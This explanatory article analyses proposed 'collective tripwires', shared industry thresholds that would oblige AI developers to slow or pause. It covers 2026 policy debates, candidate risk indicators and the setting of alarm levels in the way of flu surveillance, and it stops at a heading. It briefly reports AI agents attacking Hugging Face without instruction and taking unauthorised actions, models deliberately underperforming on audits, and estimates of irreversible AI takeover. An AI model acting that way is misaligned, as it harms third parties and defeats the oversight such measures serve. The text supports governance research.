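# Collective tripwires for AI: shared thresholds set on industry-wide risk indicators

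## What a collective tripwire is and why it was proposed

A collective tripwire is a rule that requires every company developing advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to act once an industry-wide indicator passes a set level, regardless of which company's models moved it. The indicator is a single number that combines data on several developers, such as the total number of incidents or the speed at which the best models are improving. No such rule binds any developer as of December 2026. Most safety policies in the industry apply to a single company, and interest in a shared trigger grew during 2026 as the heads of rival companies said that the whole field should slow down.

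In an invented example, five developers, A to E, report every quarter how many times their AI agents took a serious action that nobody had authorised. They have agreed that if the five counts add up to more than 40, each will hold back its next model for sixty days. The table compares this rule with two alternatives. In one, a developer holds back its next model only when its own count passes 15. In the other, all five hold back their next models when any one developer's count passes 15.

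| Quarter | Reports from A to E | Total | Own count above 15 stops that company | Any count above 15 stops everyone | Total above 40 stops everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9, 4, 12, 7, 11 | 43 | Nobody stops | Nobody stops | All five stop |
| Second | 16, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 28 | A stops | All five stop | Nobody stops |

In the first quarter, no single company's figure is alarming but the industry's is, and only the pooled rule is triggered. In the second quarter, the pooled rule misses company A. A pooled rule therefore cannot replace companies' own thresholds. It covers a different danger, which builds up across many developers in amounts too small to alarm any of them.

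### Tripwires that bind one company

The word "tripwire" comes from policies that individual companies set for themselves. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Karnofsky (2024) described what he called if-then commitments: if a model has capability X, the company must have safeguards Y in place and will delay deployment or development if necessary. Capability X is the tripwire. One of his examples is the ability to walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. A company whose model could do this would have to make sure that ordinary users cannot easily get that help from it.

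Karnofsky wanted to reserve tripwires for cases where safeguards are hard to build and the possible damage is very large. He looked for threats with a nontrivial chance of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion, or a substantial chance of one costing more than $10 billion. He left enforcement and transparency aside.

The Seoul commitments spread this approach across the industry in May 2024, when sixteen companies at an international AI summit in Seoul pledged to publish frameworks of this type before the next summit, in France. Each company would set its own thresholds for intolerable risk, and each promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them. By December 2024, Karnofsky counted three relatively detailed frameworks, from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Although the companies made the pledge jointly, if one company's model crosses that company's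 threshold, the other fifteen have no obligation to act.

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett had already proposed a shared duty in 2023. Under their scheme, called coordinated pausing, if one company's model fails a safety test, the other companies pause as well. They described four versions, ranging from voluntary to legally required. The trigger is still a single model's result, as in the fifth column of the table. A collective tripwire would work the same way if its pooled indicator were the highest figure that any company reports instead of the sum. The way the figures are combined therefore determines how much the trigger reflects the whole industry and how much it reflects the company with the worst figure.

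### Anthropic's argument from total risk

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, made the best-known argument for looking at the industry as a whole when it withdrew a promise to pause if its safeguards were not ready in time. The promise was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, which was the first if-then policy from any AI company and required stronger safeguards as capabilities increased. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a third version that no longer contains the promise.

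In the introduction to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic justifies a collective tripwire by describing a "collective action problem". Anthropic argues that the risk that matters to society comes from all AI developers together. If one developer stopped to build safeguards while others continued with weak ones, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit. The world could end up less safe than if nobody had stopped. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

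The company therefore split its policy in two. One part lists what it plans to do regardless of its competitors. The other lists more demanding measures that it recommends for every frontier developer (a company developing AI at or near the highest current level of capability) but says it cannot promise to take alone. An appendix adds a few commitments that depend on how competitors behave.

A second argument concerns evidence. In announcing the new version, Anthropic (2026) explained that it had once hoped to publish evidence when a model crossed a threshold and persuade other companies and governments to act too. In effect, this would have turned its single-company tripwires into collective ones. That mostly failed. Its models began to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that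 the risk was high either. It supported a longer laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous, and by the time such studies finish, stronger models are available. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity". It applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution, but the uncertain evidence gave it little to persuade rivals with.

An advantage of agreeing on a measure and a level in advance is that rivals don't need to be persuaded later. But the agreement doesn't make ambiguous test results any clearer, and adding up five unclear results still gives an unclear total.

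The February argument supports a shared *duty* but does not by itself show that the *trigger* should be pooled, since coordinated pausing would also prevent the weakest developer from setting the pace. There are two possible further reasons for pooling. The first is the thinly spread risk of the first quarter in the table. Anthropic's policy has a procedure for a related case, in which the risk from the whole industry is high and the company justifies going ahead partly because its own models add little to it. Every developer could truthfully make that defence at once while the total kept rising. The second is the incentive not to declare that a threshold has been reached. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, report that this incentive was a further justification for rewriting Anthropic's policy, because reaching a threshold under the old version would have brought very costly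 safeguards or even a pause. With a pooled indicator, no company makes that declaration alone, although each still supplies some of the figures.

### The objection that this excuses broken promises

Critics worry that every developer can use the same reasoning. If each company may continue because the others would, none will stop, and companies labeled "cautious" will behave exactly like the incautious ones.

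Williams and Freund, writing for the research group GovAI, argue that dropping the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They add that many companies had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, with eleven adopting similar ones since 2023, and that some may now weaken theirs and cite the precedent. They also say that some observers lost trust in Anthropic's promises generally. Finally, they argue that if collective action is the core of the problem, Anthropic should, by its own logic, push harder for regulation than it has.

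Williams and Freund question a premise of the February argument, in which Anthropic treats its rivals' conduct as more or less fixed, so that if one company stops, the others go on. They think that an actual pause would have been a credible signal that the danger was serious, and could have galvanised action on the collective problem. In their view, a published report concluding that risk is unacceptably high would not get the same reaction if the company released the model anyway. No one has tested this, so both sides are guessing how rivals would respond.

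Even so, Williams and Freund came round to a fairly favourable view. The old promise was weaker than it sounded, because although the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", every version from the second on let it lower its safeguards whenever a competitor was about to pass one of its thresholds without equivalent measures. Williams and Freund had already thought an actual pause unlikely, and they prefer a company that is honest about its constraints to one that maintains a promise it will not follow. They also note that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place.

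That seems a fair verdict on the rewrite, but the general objection still holds. A company can keep its own stopping point while campaigning for a shared one. The collective action problem explains why pausing alone hurts the company and may do little good, but it does not show that a company should continue at any level of risk while it waits for the others. If companies drop their unilateral promises and no collective rule replaces them, no level of total risk will require anyone to stop.

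### The calls of 2026

Over the rest of the year, the idea of slowing down together spread from one company's policy document to public appeals. Prompted by the growing use of AI to build AI, Anthropic called on 4 June for a way to slow or temporarily pause frontier development that each participant could verify. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, and that trend could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors. Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It thought this would require several well-funded labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and it warned that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos.

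The June text comes close to specifying a collective tripwire. Anthropic writes that a credible pause must settle what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, but leaves all three open. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* presents recursive self-improvement as the trigger Anthropic names. This is imprecise, because Anthropic describes the danger but gives no measurement that would show that it had arrived. The article is accurate on the larger point that there were no agreed thresholds for "too fast" and no body with the standing to call a pause.

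In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They observed that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down unilaterally, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast capabilities advance, without necessarily stopping. The request does not specify a risk indicator or a threshold, and it does not oblige the signatories' employers to do anything.

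Company heads joined the discussion in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for a slower pace. Progress had sped up sharply since the summer, largely because AI was helping to build AI, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without being asked to. He noted that similar, less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, and urged every frontier company to act as if the OpenAI incident had been its own. The idea behind a pooled incident count is very similar. His plan has three steps. First, companies admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access. Next, companies in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Finally, democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

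Rivals responded within hours, as Berkowitz (2026) recorded on 12 September in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Elon Musk of SpaceX wrote that "Dario is right", Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need to pace the frontier, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work. None of these short endorsements specifies a trigger. The plan they endorsed comes closer to a collective tripwire because it sets a threshold on an industry-wide quantity, the rate of progress, but its three-step outline does not say how to measure that rate or what the limit should be. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes a related proposal from later in Amodei's essay for an international "speed limit" on self-improving AI, which he ranked as harder to achieve than a ban on narrow dangerous uses or shared testing before release.

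Two doubts arose immediately. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asked whether the industry should police itself at all, and pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race he proposed to slow. Amodei himself raised the second doubt, that Chinese projects would pull ahead if US companies slowed down by more than their lead. This is the February argument applied to countries instead of companies. It also means there would be a limit to how much restraint a tripwire covering only American developers could require.

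By the end of November, Amodei had turned to legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that halting AI development was infeasible and undesirable, and listed speed limits on self-improvement and pacing among five principles for a law. Anthropic's first step, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), was to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. This waiting period is fixed and doesn't depend on a risk indicator. Anthropic's scaling policy does include a threshold on the rate of AI progress, but both measures bind only Anthropic.

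### The parts a working tripwire needs

These calls leave most of the collective tripwire undesigned. The five developers from the example would find the gaps if they tried to apply their limit of 40.

The companies first need an indicator that measures the same thing at each of them. If company A logs every forbidden command that its agents attempt and company B logs only those that succeed, the total is meaningless. They also need a reason for the alarm level, since a limit of 25 might stop the industry when the risk has not risen, and a limit of 80 might stop it too late. Finally, they need every company to report truthfully. In the first quarter, company C could have kept the total at 39 by reporting 8 incidents instead of 12, which would have avoided the delay for itself and its four rivals.

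A person or body called the certifier must then add up the figures and declare that the total has passed the threshold, an event called a crossing. The companies' duties start with this declaration. The response rule sets what each company must do next and for how long. The same duty can burden companies unequally, since sixty days without a new model would hurt a company about to release one but barely affect one that released last week. Each company would also gain by free riding, that is, by benefiting from the others' restraint without restraining itself. The last part is legal force, which determines what anyone can do if company E releases its model on the tenth day.

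## Indicators that describe the whole industry

The five developers in the example pooled their incident counts, but a collective tripwire could use other numbers. The table lists six that appear in the 2026 proposals or follow from them. They differ in how closely they track danger and in how much the companies would have to disclose.

| Indicator | Input | How to combine it | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
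| Highest capability score | A test-based score for each developer's best model | Take the maximum | Points on a scale |
| Speed of progress | Record scores and their dates | Divide the rise in the record by the time it took | Points a year |
| Summed expected harm | Number of attacks, chance of success, damage per success | Multiply the three, subtract the harm without AI, add up | Dollars or deaths a year |
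| Probability of at least one catastrophe | Each developer's risk pᵢ in a given period | 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ) | A percentage |
| Pooled incident count | Each developer's reports | Add up | Incidents a quarter |
| Compute share | Computing power spent on capability research, and in total | Divide the industry's first sum by its second | A percentage |

### The highest capability score

The simplest indicator is the score of the best model that any developer has built. For example, every developer might have to act once any model reaches 180 points. The scale has to cover several years of models, which a single benchmark (a standard set of test questions or tasks) cannot do. The best models soon solve nearly everything on an old benchmark, and older models solve nothing on a new one.

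The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. They give each AI model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and assume that

score = σ(α × (C − D))

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. With a slope of 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73%, and a model two units above scores 88%. A steeper slope means that the benchmark's tasks are about equally hard, so scores climb from low to high over a short range of capability.

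Nobody can observe C, D or α directly, so Ho and colleagues used a standard least-squares fit to find the values that best reproduce all known scores at once. They had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and dropped any model with results on three benchmarks or fewer. An old model and a new one may have no benchmark in common, but they can still be compared through models in between that have scores on both old and new benchmarks.

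The fit determines only the relative distances between models. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all predicted scores unchanged, and so does stretching the scale while flattening the slopes to match. The scale therefore needs two fixed points. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, reports that Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one ECI point is a twentieth of the distance between them.

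Epoch AI refits the whole index as it adds models and benchmarks, which causes trouble for any threshold at a fixed level. Globaia, a site that charts the data, warns that earlier scores can shift by a few points. Lee put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. By 11 November 2026, Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, had it at 169. Whatever the reason for the change, it would have moved the model from below a limit of 168 to above it. The companies would have to freeze one version of the index for official use and agree in advance on when to replace it.

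A single score also does not show what a model is good at. On Epoch AI's separate scores for mathematics and software engineering, Lee found that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. Similarly, in the fit by Ho and colleagues, Claude models scored higher than predicted on a coding benchmark, and Google's Gemini models scored higher than predicted on a benchmark that uses images. A general score could therefore cross a limit because models got better at mathematics, even if they got no better at attacking computer systems. A narrower index would help, such as the Cyber ECI that Epoch AI already includes in its *Data Insights*.

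A high ECI score also doesn't mean that a model can do a person's job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee.

Finally, a maximum does not show how many developers have reached a level. The figure is the same whether one company or five are at 170, although five companies have five sets of safeguards that can fail.

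### Speed of progress

A tripwire could instead respond to how fast the record rises. In the simplest version, developers must slow down if the best score rises by more than an agreed number of points in a year. *How to pace the US frontier*, from the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, lists measured capability among the quantities a government could limit. It suggests a measure like the ECI, preferably with some private benchmarks to make it harder for companies to game.

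According to Epoch AI, the record has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, which work through a problem at length before answering. Non-reasoning models improved by only 6 points a year. Ho and colleagues had earlier found a rate fairly close to the faster figure. They measured 0.55 units a year on their original scale, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 0.84 units apart, which converts to about 13 ECI points a year.

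An advantage of a rate over a level is that the benchmarks don't have to capture everything that matters about a model, as long as they register change. A rate also directly reflects the worry behind the calls of 2026, that AI is speeding up its own development. Two published thresholds use a rate.

### Anthropic's doubling test

Anthropic's scaling policy has a threshold for automated research that a company can reach in either of two ways. The first is that Anthropic's own models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is a "dramatic acceleration" in the pace of AI progress. Anthropic counts this as met if it observes or expects "double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities" and the automation of research plausibly explains much of the doubling.

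The second route names no company, and Anthropic's notes on the July 2026 revision refer to "the overall rate of AI progress", so the test seems to concern the whole field. But Anthropic alone decides whether the field has passed it. The policy therefore uses an industry-wide indicator for a single company's tripwire.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of baseline progress in one year. In Anthropic's example, computing power grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient in a baseline year, for a ninefold gain. Two such years give an 81-fold gain, so the doubled rate is 81-fold in one year, not 18-fold.

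Before July, the policy compared progress only with the rate Anthropic would expect if AI were not contributing significantly to AI research. By that measure, progress could be twice the expected rate without visibly speeding up, if AI tools were only making up for a slowdown elsewhere, such as a shortage of chips. Anthropic decided that this case should not count, since the same balance could continue and need not lead to runaway acceleration.

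The revised test also requires progress to double relative to a second baseline, the fastest rate Anthropic has observed over at least three model generations, again without significant AI contributions. It requires that further acceleration "seems likely", whereas the older text required only that it "could" follow. These changes make the threshold harder to reach. They also make it easier to check, because the historical rate is on record, while nobody can observe how fast AI would have advanced without AI. Anthropic still says that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

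### Five times the trend for three months

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes a single threshold meant to fit the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A company would cross it when a model causes progress at least five times faster than trend for at least three months.

The factor of five comes from OpenAI's policy, which refers to a generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. To reconcile this with Anthropic's doubling, Anterola and colleagues compare how much progress above trend each test allows. If the trend is r points a year, a year at double speed adds r points above trend. Progress at five times the trend adds 4r points a year above it, or 4r × m/12 over m months. The two amounts are equal when m is 3.

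In practice, they take a company's newest record model and compare it with one that the company released at least three months earlier:

speed = (newer score − older score) / (newer date − older date)

They then divide this rate by the company's own baseline rate. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 161 in April 2026, about 134 days after Claude Opus 4.5 scored 145, which is a rate of 43.6 points a year. The baseline, from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, is 16.4 points a year, so Mythos improved at 2.66 times the baseline and did not cross the threshold. These scores come from Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which uses different benchmarks from Epoch AI's.

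The equivalence holds for the amount of extra progress but not for its timing. If progress ran at exactly double the trend for five years, it would meet Anthropic's test after the first year (provided that automation was the cause) but would never meet the harmonized test. Anterola and colleagues intend their threshold as a floor that every company could accept, and leave companies free to set stricter ones. As a trigger for the whole industry, it would respond to a sudden burst of progress but not to a long, steady acceleration.

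The test also measures each company separately, so a company that is catching up can look alarming when the frontier is moving normally. Replacing the company's own scores with the industry's records would make the test collective. If a company ends a period in the lead, the industry's record rose at the same rate as the company's scores if it also started in the lead, and more slowly if it started behind. For example, between 24 November 2025 and 9 June 2026, Epoch AI's scores for Anthropic's best model rose from 150.0 to 162.5, or 23 points a year. The industry's record started higher, at 153.1, because Google was ahead, so it rose by only 17 points a year.

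Both versions react late. Anterola and colleagues point out that a new model's gains come from work done before that model existed. By the time its score shows an acceleration, the company already has a stronger model to speed up the next round of research.

### A doubling test on the records of 2026

If the baseline is 14 points a year, a doubling test requires a rise of 28 points a year. The table applies this test to the record scores, using Epoch AI's figures up to June. In November, *The Epoch Brief* gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174. *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops AI Index as MMLU Loses Relevance* (Voss, 2026) dates the model's release to 9 November.

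| From | To | Days | Rise | Points a year | At least 28? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.3 Codex, 5 February | 56 | 1.15 | 7.5 | No |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, 5 February | GPT-5.4 Pro, 5 March | 28 | 2.33 | 30.4 | Yes |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, 5 February | GPT-5.5 Pro, 23 April | 77 | 5.49 | 26.0 | No |
| GPT-5.5 Pro, 23 April | Claude Fable 5, 9 June | 47 | 0.77 | 6.0 | No |
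| Claude Fable 5, 9 June | Claude Fable 5.2, 9 November | 153 | 11.5 | 27.5 | No |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | Claude Fable 5.2, 9 November | 356 | 20.9 | 21.5 | No |

February 2026 passes the test, and the eight weeks before it show little progress. Changes over short windows mostly reflect release dates and noise. Epoch AI's 90% range for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, so a gain of one or two points over a previous record is well within the margin of error.

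The rate for the five months to November is half a point a year below the limit, a gap small enough to come from rounding the final score. If the exact score were 174.3, the industry would have crossed the limit. If it were 174.0 but a refit had raised the June score by three points, as happened to GPT-6 Astra, the rate would be only about 20 points a year. The last row is closest to Anthropic's definition, which compares whole years, and shows progress at about one and a half times the baseline.

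Even a large jump can be hard to distinguish from ordinary scatter. Epoch AI's trend line, fitted to the records up to June, projected 168 for 12 November, with a 90% range from 164.5 to 174.1. Claude Fable 5.2 was six points above the projection, at the upper edge of that range.

The choice of baseline matters more than the choice of window. Anthropic does not specify in its current policy when AI began to contribute significantly to AI research, so it is unclear which years count. If the baseline is the non-reasoning models' rate of 6 points a year, double is 12, and the industry has been above that since 2024. Epoch AI earlier estimated the older rate at about 8 points a year and the newer one at about 15. Double the older rate would then be 16, which is slightly above the newer trend but below the rate for the year to November. Anterola and colleagues rightly want the baseline period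 fixed in advance, because a baseline that moves forward with the data would rise with any acceleration and could hide it.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives some reason to prefer the higher baseline, because it links the speed-up of 2024 to reasoning models and their training methods, not to automated research. It also gives a reason for caution about the ECI. Three of the report's four measures of capability sped up, but all three lean towards mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers automatically. The fourth, which gives models five attempts to write working code without outside tools, showed no acceleration.

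Epoch AI also warns that more frequent releases can look like faster progress. If a company splits one large improvement into three small releases, the record starts rising earlier even though the final model arrives on the same day. Drawing straight lines between successive records reduces this effect. A one-year window would reduce it further, but the tripwire might then take many months to detect a real acceleration, when time would be short.

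### Summed expected harm

Capability scores say nothing about safeguards. A powerful model that only vetted customers can use has the same ECI score as one that anyone can download. Expected harm takes the difference into account. For each type of attack, Anterola and colleagues multiply three quantities:

expected harm = attempts a year × chance of success × damage per success

They compute this with and without AI and add up the differences across all types of attack. A further factor adjusts for how widely the model is available.

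For example, they assume that without AI there are 80 million attempts a year to steal passwords through deceptive messages, of which 10% succeed at a cost of $10,000 each, for a total of $80 billion. In their estimate, a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview adds 20% more attempts, or 16 million, of which 12% succeed. The extra harm is 16 million × 0.12 × $10,000, or $19.2 billion a year. Across ten types of cyberattack, the extra harm is $67.9 billion if the public can use the model through an ordinary online service. It doubles if anyone can download the model, and falls to $0.32 billion if only approved customers have access.

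Adding up expected harm across developers would overstate the industry's total, because the developers' contributions overlap. Correlation is not the problem, since expected values can be added even if the underlying events are correlated. Anterola and colleagues estimate $55.9 billion for a model at the level of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which would bring the sum for two companies to $123.8 billion. But a criminal who already has one good model does not attack twice as many people when a second appears, so the true total is probably much closer to the larger of the two companies' estimates. A better method would be to estimate the harm from all available models together, compared with a world without them. That would be enough for a collective trigger, although it would not show how much each company contributed.

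The larger problem is the quality of the inputs. Anterola and colleagues call most of their values illustrative, including the factors for availability. Their starting point, a worldwide cybercrime cost of $500 billion a year, has a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion, and the $67.9 billion figure scales with it, from $13.6 billion to $135.8 billion. For one important type of attack, they get a success rate of 60% from a test of AI agents on a simulated company network but 8.4% from multiplying estimates for each stage, and they do not resolve the difference. They give no harm figure for biological weapons because there have been too few sophisticated attacks to estimate any of the three quantities. Whether a dollar limit is crossed would currently depend more on the choice of assumptions than on changes in the world.

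### The probability of at least one catastrophe

For a disaster that would be irreversible, the relevant quantity is the chance that it happens at all. If developer *i* has a probability pᵢ of causing a catastrophe in some period, and the developers' risks are independent, then the chance that at least one of them does so is

P = 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ)

If developers' risks are independent, the chance that all of them avoid a catastrophe is the product of their individual chances of avoiding one. Suppose that five companies each run a risk of 0.5% a month, under a company limit of 1%. The chance that all five get through the month without a catastrophe is 0.995⁵, or 97.5%, so the industry's risk is about 2.5%. A shared limit of 2% would stop all five, even though each complies with its company limit.

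The AI Futures Project comes closest to proposing such an indicator. Under its proposal, a government would require, for example, that each company incur less than 1% existential risk a month. Several outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's risk for a coming period. The official figure would be a weighted average of their estimates, with the same weights used for every company.

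The 1% comes from an illustrative calculation. The group supposes that, at full speed, it takes 18 months to get from AI that can fully automate coding to AI that outperforms the best human experts at almost everything. It puts the risk of an irreversible AI takeover at 75% without regulation and around 40% with its system of limits. It says 40% corresponds to roughly 1% a month for each of three companies. Three companies over 18 months make 54 company-months, for which the formula gives 1 − 0.99⁵⁴, or about 42%.

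The calculation starts from a total risk, but the resulting rule limits each company separately, so the total can still rise. A fourth company at 1% a month would raise the 18-month risk to 51.5%. Six more months with three companies would bring the total to the same level, since both cases make 72 company-months. The added time is a particular problem for a policy of pacing, because slower development means more months at risk, and the total rises unless the monthly risk falls as well. A collective limit would set the industry's monthly risk at about 3%, and the arrival of a fourth company would then reduce each company's share to about 0.75%.

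These totals assume that the companies' risks are independent, which is doubtful. Developers use similar training methods, hire from the same pool of people and copy each other's safeguards, so one undiscovered flaw could affect several of them. If 0.3 percentage points of each company's 0.5% risk came from a single cause that would strike all five at once, and the other 0.2 points came from separate causes, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.997 × 0.998⁵, or about 1.3%. If the entire risk had one shared cause, the total would be 0.5%. For three companies that each have a 1% monthly risk, full correlation would lower the 18-month total from 42% to 16.5%.

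The lower figure does not necessarily mean less danger. The expected number of companies that fail in a month stays the same, but the failures happen together, when no unaffected developer is left to help contain them. If one failure is enough to end human control, this hardly matters, and the lower total is the right one. For lesser disasters, a tripwire based on this formula could become less likely to trigger just as companies became more alike. Assessors who don't know the correlation can still give limits, because the total is at least the largest individual risk and at most the sum of all the risks. For the five companies, the total is between 0.5% and 2.5%.

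The individual probabilities are the weakest part. The AI Futures Project notes that the independent risk report it cites as a model contains no quantitative estimates. It also expects companies to press assessors for lower numbers. Using several assessors would reduce the effect of one person's bias, but a mistake they all shared would still affect every company's figures.

### Pooled incident counts

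An incident count doesn't depend on a theory of how AI might cause a disaster, because it records what has already happened. But it can be unclear what counts as one incident. When a group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, a register could have counted one incident or one for each agent. A single severe event could also barely change a count that includes dozens of trivial ones, unless the companies agree on how to weight incidents by severity.

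The number of incidents depends on how many AI agents are running as well as how safe each one is. If developers run ten times as many agents and each agent is five times safer, the number of incidents doubles while the rate per agent falls by 80%. The rate shows whether the technology is improving, but a collective tripwire should limit total harm, which the number of incidents reflects more closely. However, that number would eventually rise past any fixed threshold as AI spreads.

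A count also includes only the incidents that somebody notices and reports. As a rough illustration of the possible gap, Anterola and colleagues contrast an estimate of $500 billion in worldwide damage from cybercrime with the $16.6 billion in losses from the 859,532 complaints that the FBI received in 2024. The ratio of 30 to 1 exaggerates underreporting, since the larger figure covers the whole world and includes spending on defence. If the proportion of crimes that gets reported changes, the count changes even when the number of crimes stays the same. A developer that improves its monitoring, for example, will find more incidents and look more dangerous.

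### The share of compute spent on capability research

The last indicator, which measures an input to AI progress, is the share of all developers' combined computing use that goes toward making models more capable. The AI Futures Project suggests a rule for each company that sets minimum shares for serving customers and for safety research, which would leave about 5% for capability work. A collective tripwire would instead apply to the industry's combined share.

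The share of developers' combined computing power that goes to capability research could give the earliest warning, because companies must shift computing power into research before that research produces a stronger model. But the share can fall while the amount of computing power used for this research grows. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If developers' total computing power grew as quickly and they halved the share for capability research over a year, that research would still have 25% more computing power than before. A limit on the amount would avoid this problem, but it would have to be revised as algorithms become more efficient. The largest companies also dominate a combined figure, so a small developer could devote all its computing power to capability research and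 barely change it.

Classifying the work is harder than doing the arithmetic. The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capability work, and doubts that a regulator could separate the two. Serving customers is also ambiguous, because a company could train its next model on customer conversations.

### What outsiders can measure

Epoch AI already calculates the highest score and the speed of progress from its own tests and published results, without the companies' permission, so a tripwire could use both indicators almost immediately. However, they cover only released models, and automated research happens first with unreleased ones. Anterola and colleagues would prefer to date each model from when staff could first use it, and note that a company could delay a release to stay under the threshold. To close this gap, auditors would have to see test results for internal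 models and watch for models that deliberately underperform.

Estimating expected harm requires data from both outside and inside the developers. Outsiders can provide crime surveys and independent tests of hacking ability, but only the developer knows how often its safeguards fail and who its customers are. An incident count relies mainly on company reports, except when an incident injures an outsider who reports it. For the compute share, outsiders can roughly estimate total compute from chip sales, but only the companies can see how it is divided between research and other uses.

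Estimating the probability of a catastrophe requires deeper access than any other indicator, and requires it at every company. Suppose four of the five companies admit assessors, and each of the four runs an independent risk of 0.5% a month. The industry's monthly risk is then at least about 2%. The fifth company could add half a percentage point or ten, and the assessors can't use the formula to find out which.

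## Setting the level that counts as a crossing: methods from disease surveillance

Once developers have chosen an indicator, they have to decide how high it may go before everyone must act. The opening example set the limit at 40 incidents a quarter without justifying it. If the five companies normally report a combined 30 incidents a quarter, and incidents happen independently, chance alone would take the total above 40 in about 3% of quarters. If they normally report 38, that rises to about a third of quarters. The companies therefore need to know their normal total before they can choose a limit.

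Public health agencies have long faced the same problem. They pool case reports from many doctors and laboratories, estimate how many cases to expect without an outbreak, and raise an alarm when the count is well above that. The alarm can sound when there is no outbreak (a false alarm), miss a real outbreak, or sound too late. Its sensitivity is the share of real outbreaks it detects. A higher alarm level means fewer false alarms but also lower sensitivity and longer delays.

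### The US flu baseline

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, tracks what share of visits to doctors are for influenza-like illness, which means a fever with a cough or sore throat. According to CDC's *U.S. Influenza Surveillance*, the agency sets its alarm level in three steps:

1. Each week, about 4,000 healthcare providers report their total visits and their visits for influenza-like illness. CDC weights the figures by state population to get a national percentage.
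2. CDC picks out the weeks of the last three seasons in which there was almost no flu. These are runs of at least two weeks that each had less than 2% of the season's positive flu tests in public health laboratories.
3. It takes the average percentage of visits in those quiet weeks and adds two standard deviations. (The standard deviation measures how far the weekly figures typically stray from their average.)

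The result for the 2025–26 season was 3.1%. For example, an average of 2.5% and a standard deviation of 0.3 points would give that figure.

The second step relies on laboratory tests, which are separate from the visits CDC counts, so CDC has independent evidence that the quiet weeks were quiet. It also calculates a baseline for each of ten regions, from 2.0% around Kansas to 4.5% around New York, and warns against applying the national figure to a region. A level of 3% would be high around Kansas but normal around New York. Incident counts would similarly differ between AI developers that run different numbers of agents.

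A threshold two standard deviations above the mean is low for an alarm checked weekly. If the weekly figures follow a normal distribution, a quiet week has a 2.3% chance of exceeding it. Over 52 independent quiet weeks, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.977⁵², or about 70%. With three standard deviations, the weekly chance is 0.135% and the yearly chance is about 7%. CDC can tolerate the lower threshold because it interprets the figure alongside laboratory and hospital data, but under a collective tripwire a single false alarm could halt an industry.

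### The moving epidemic method

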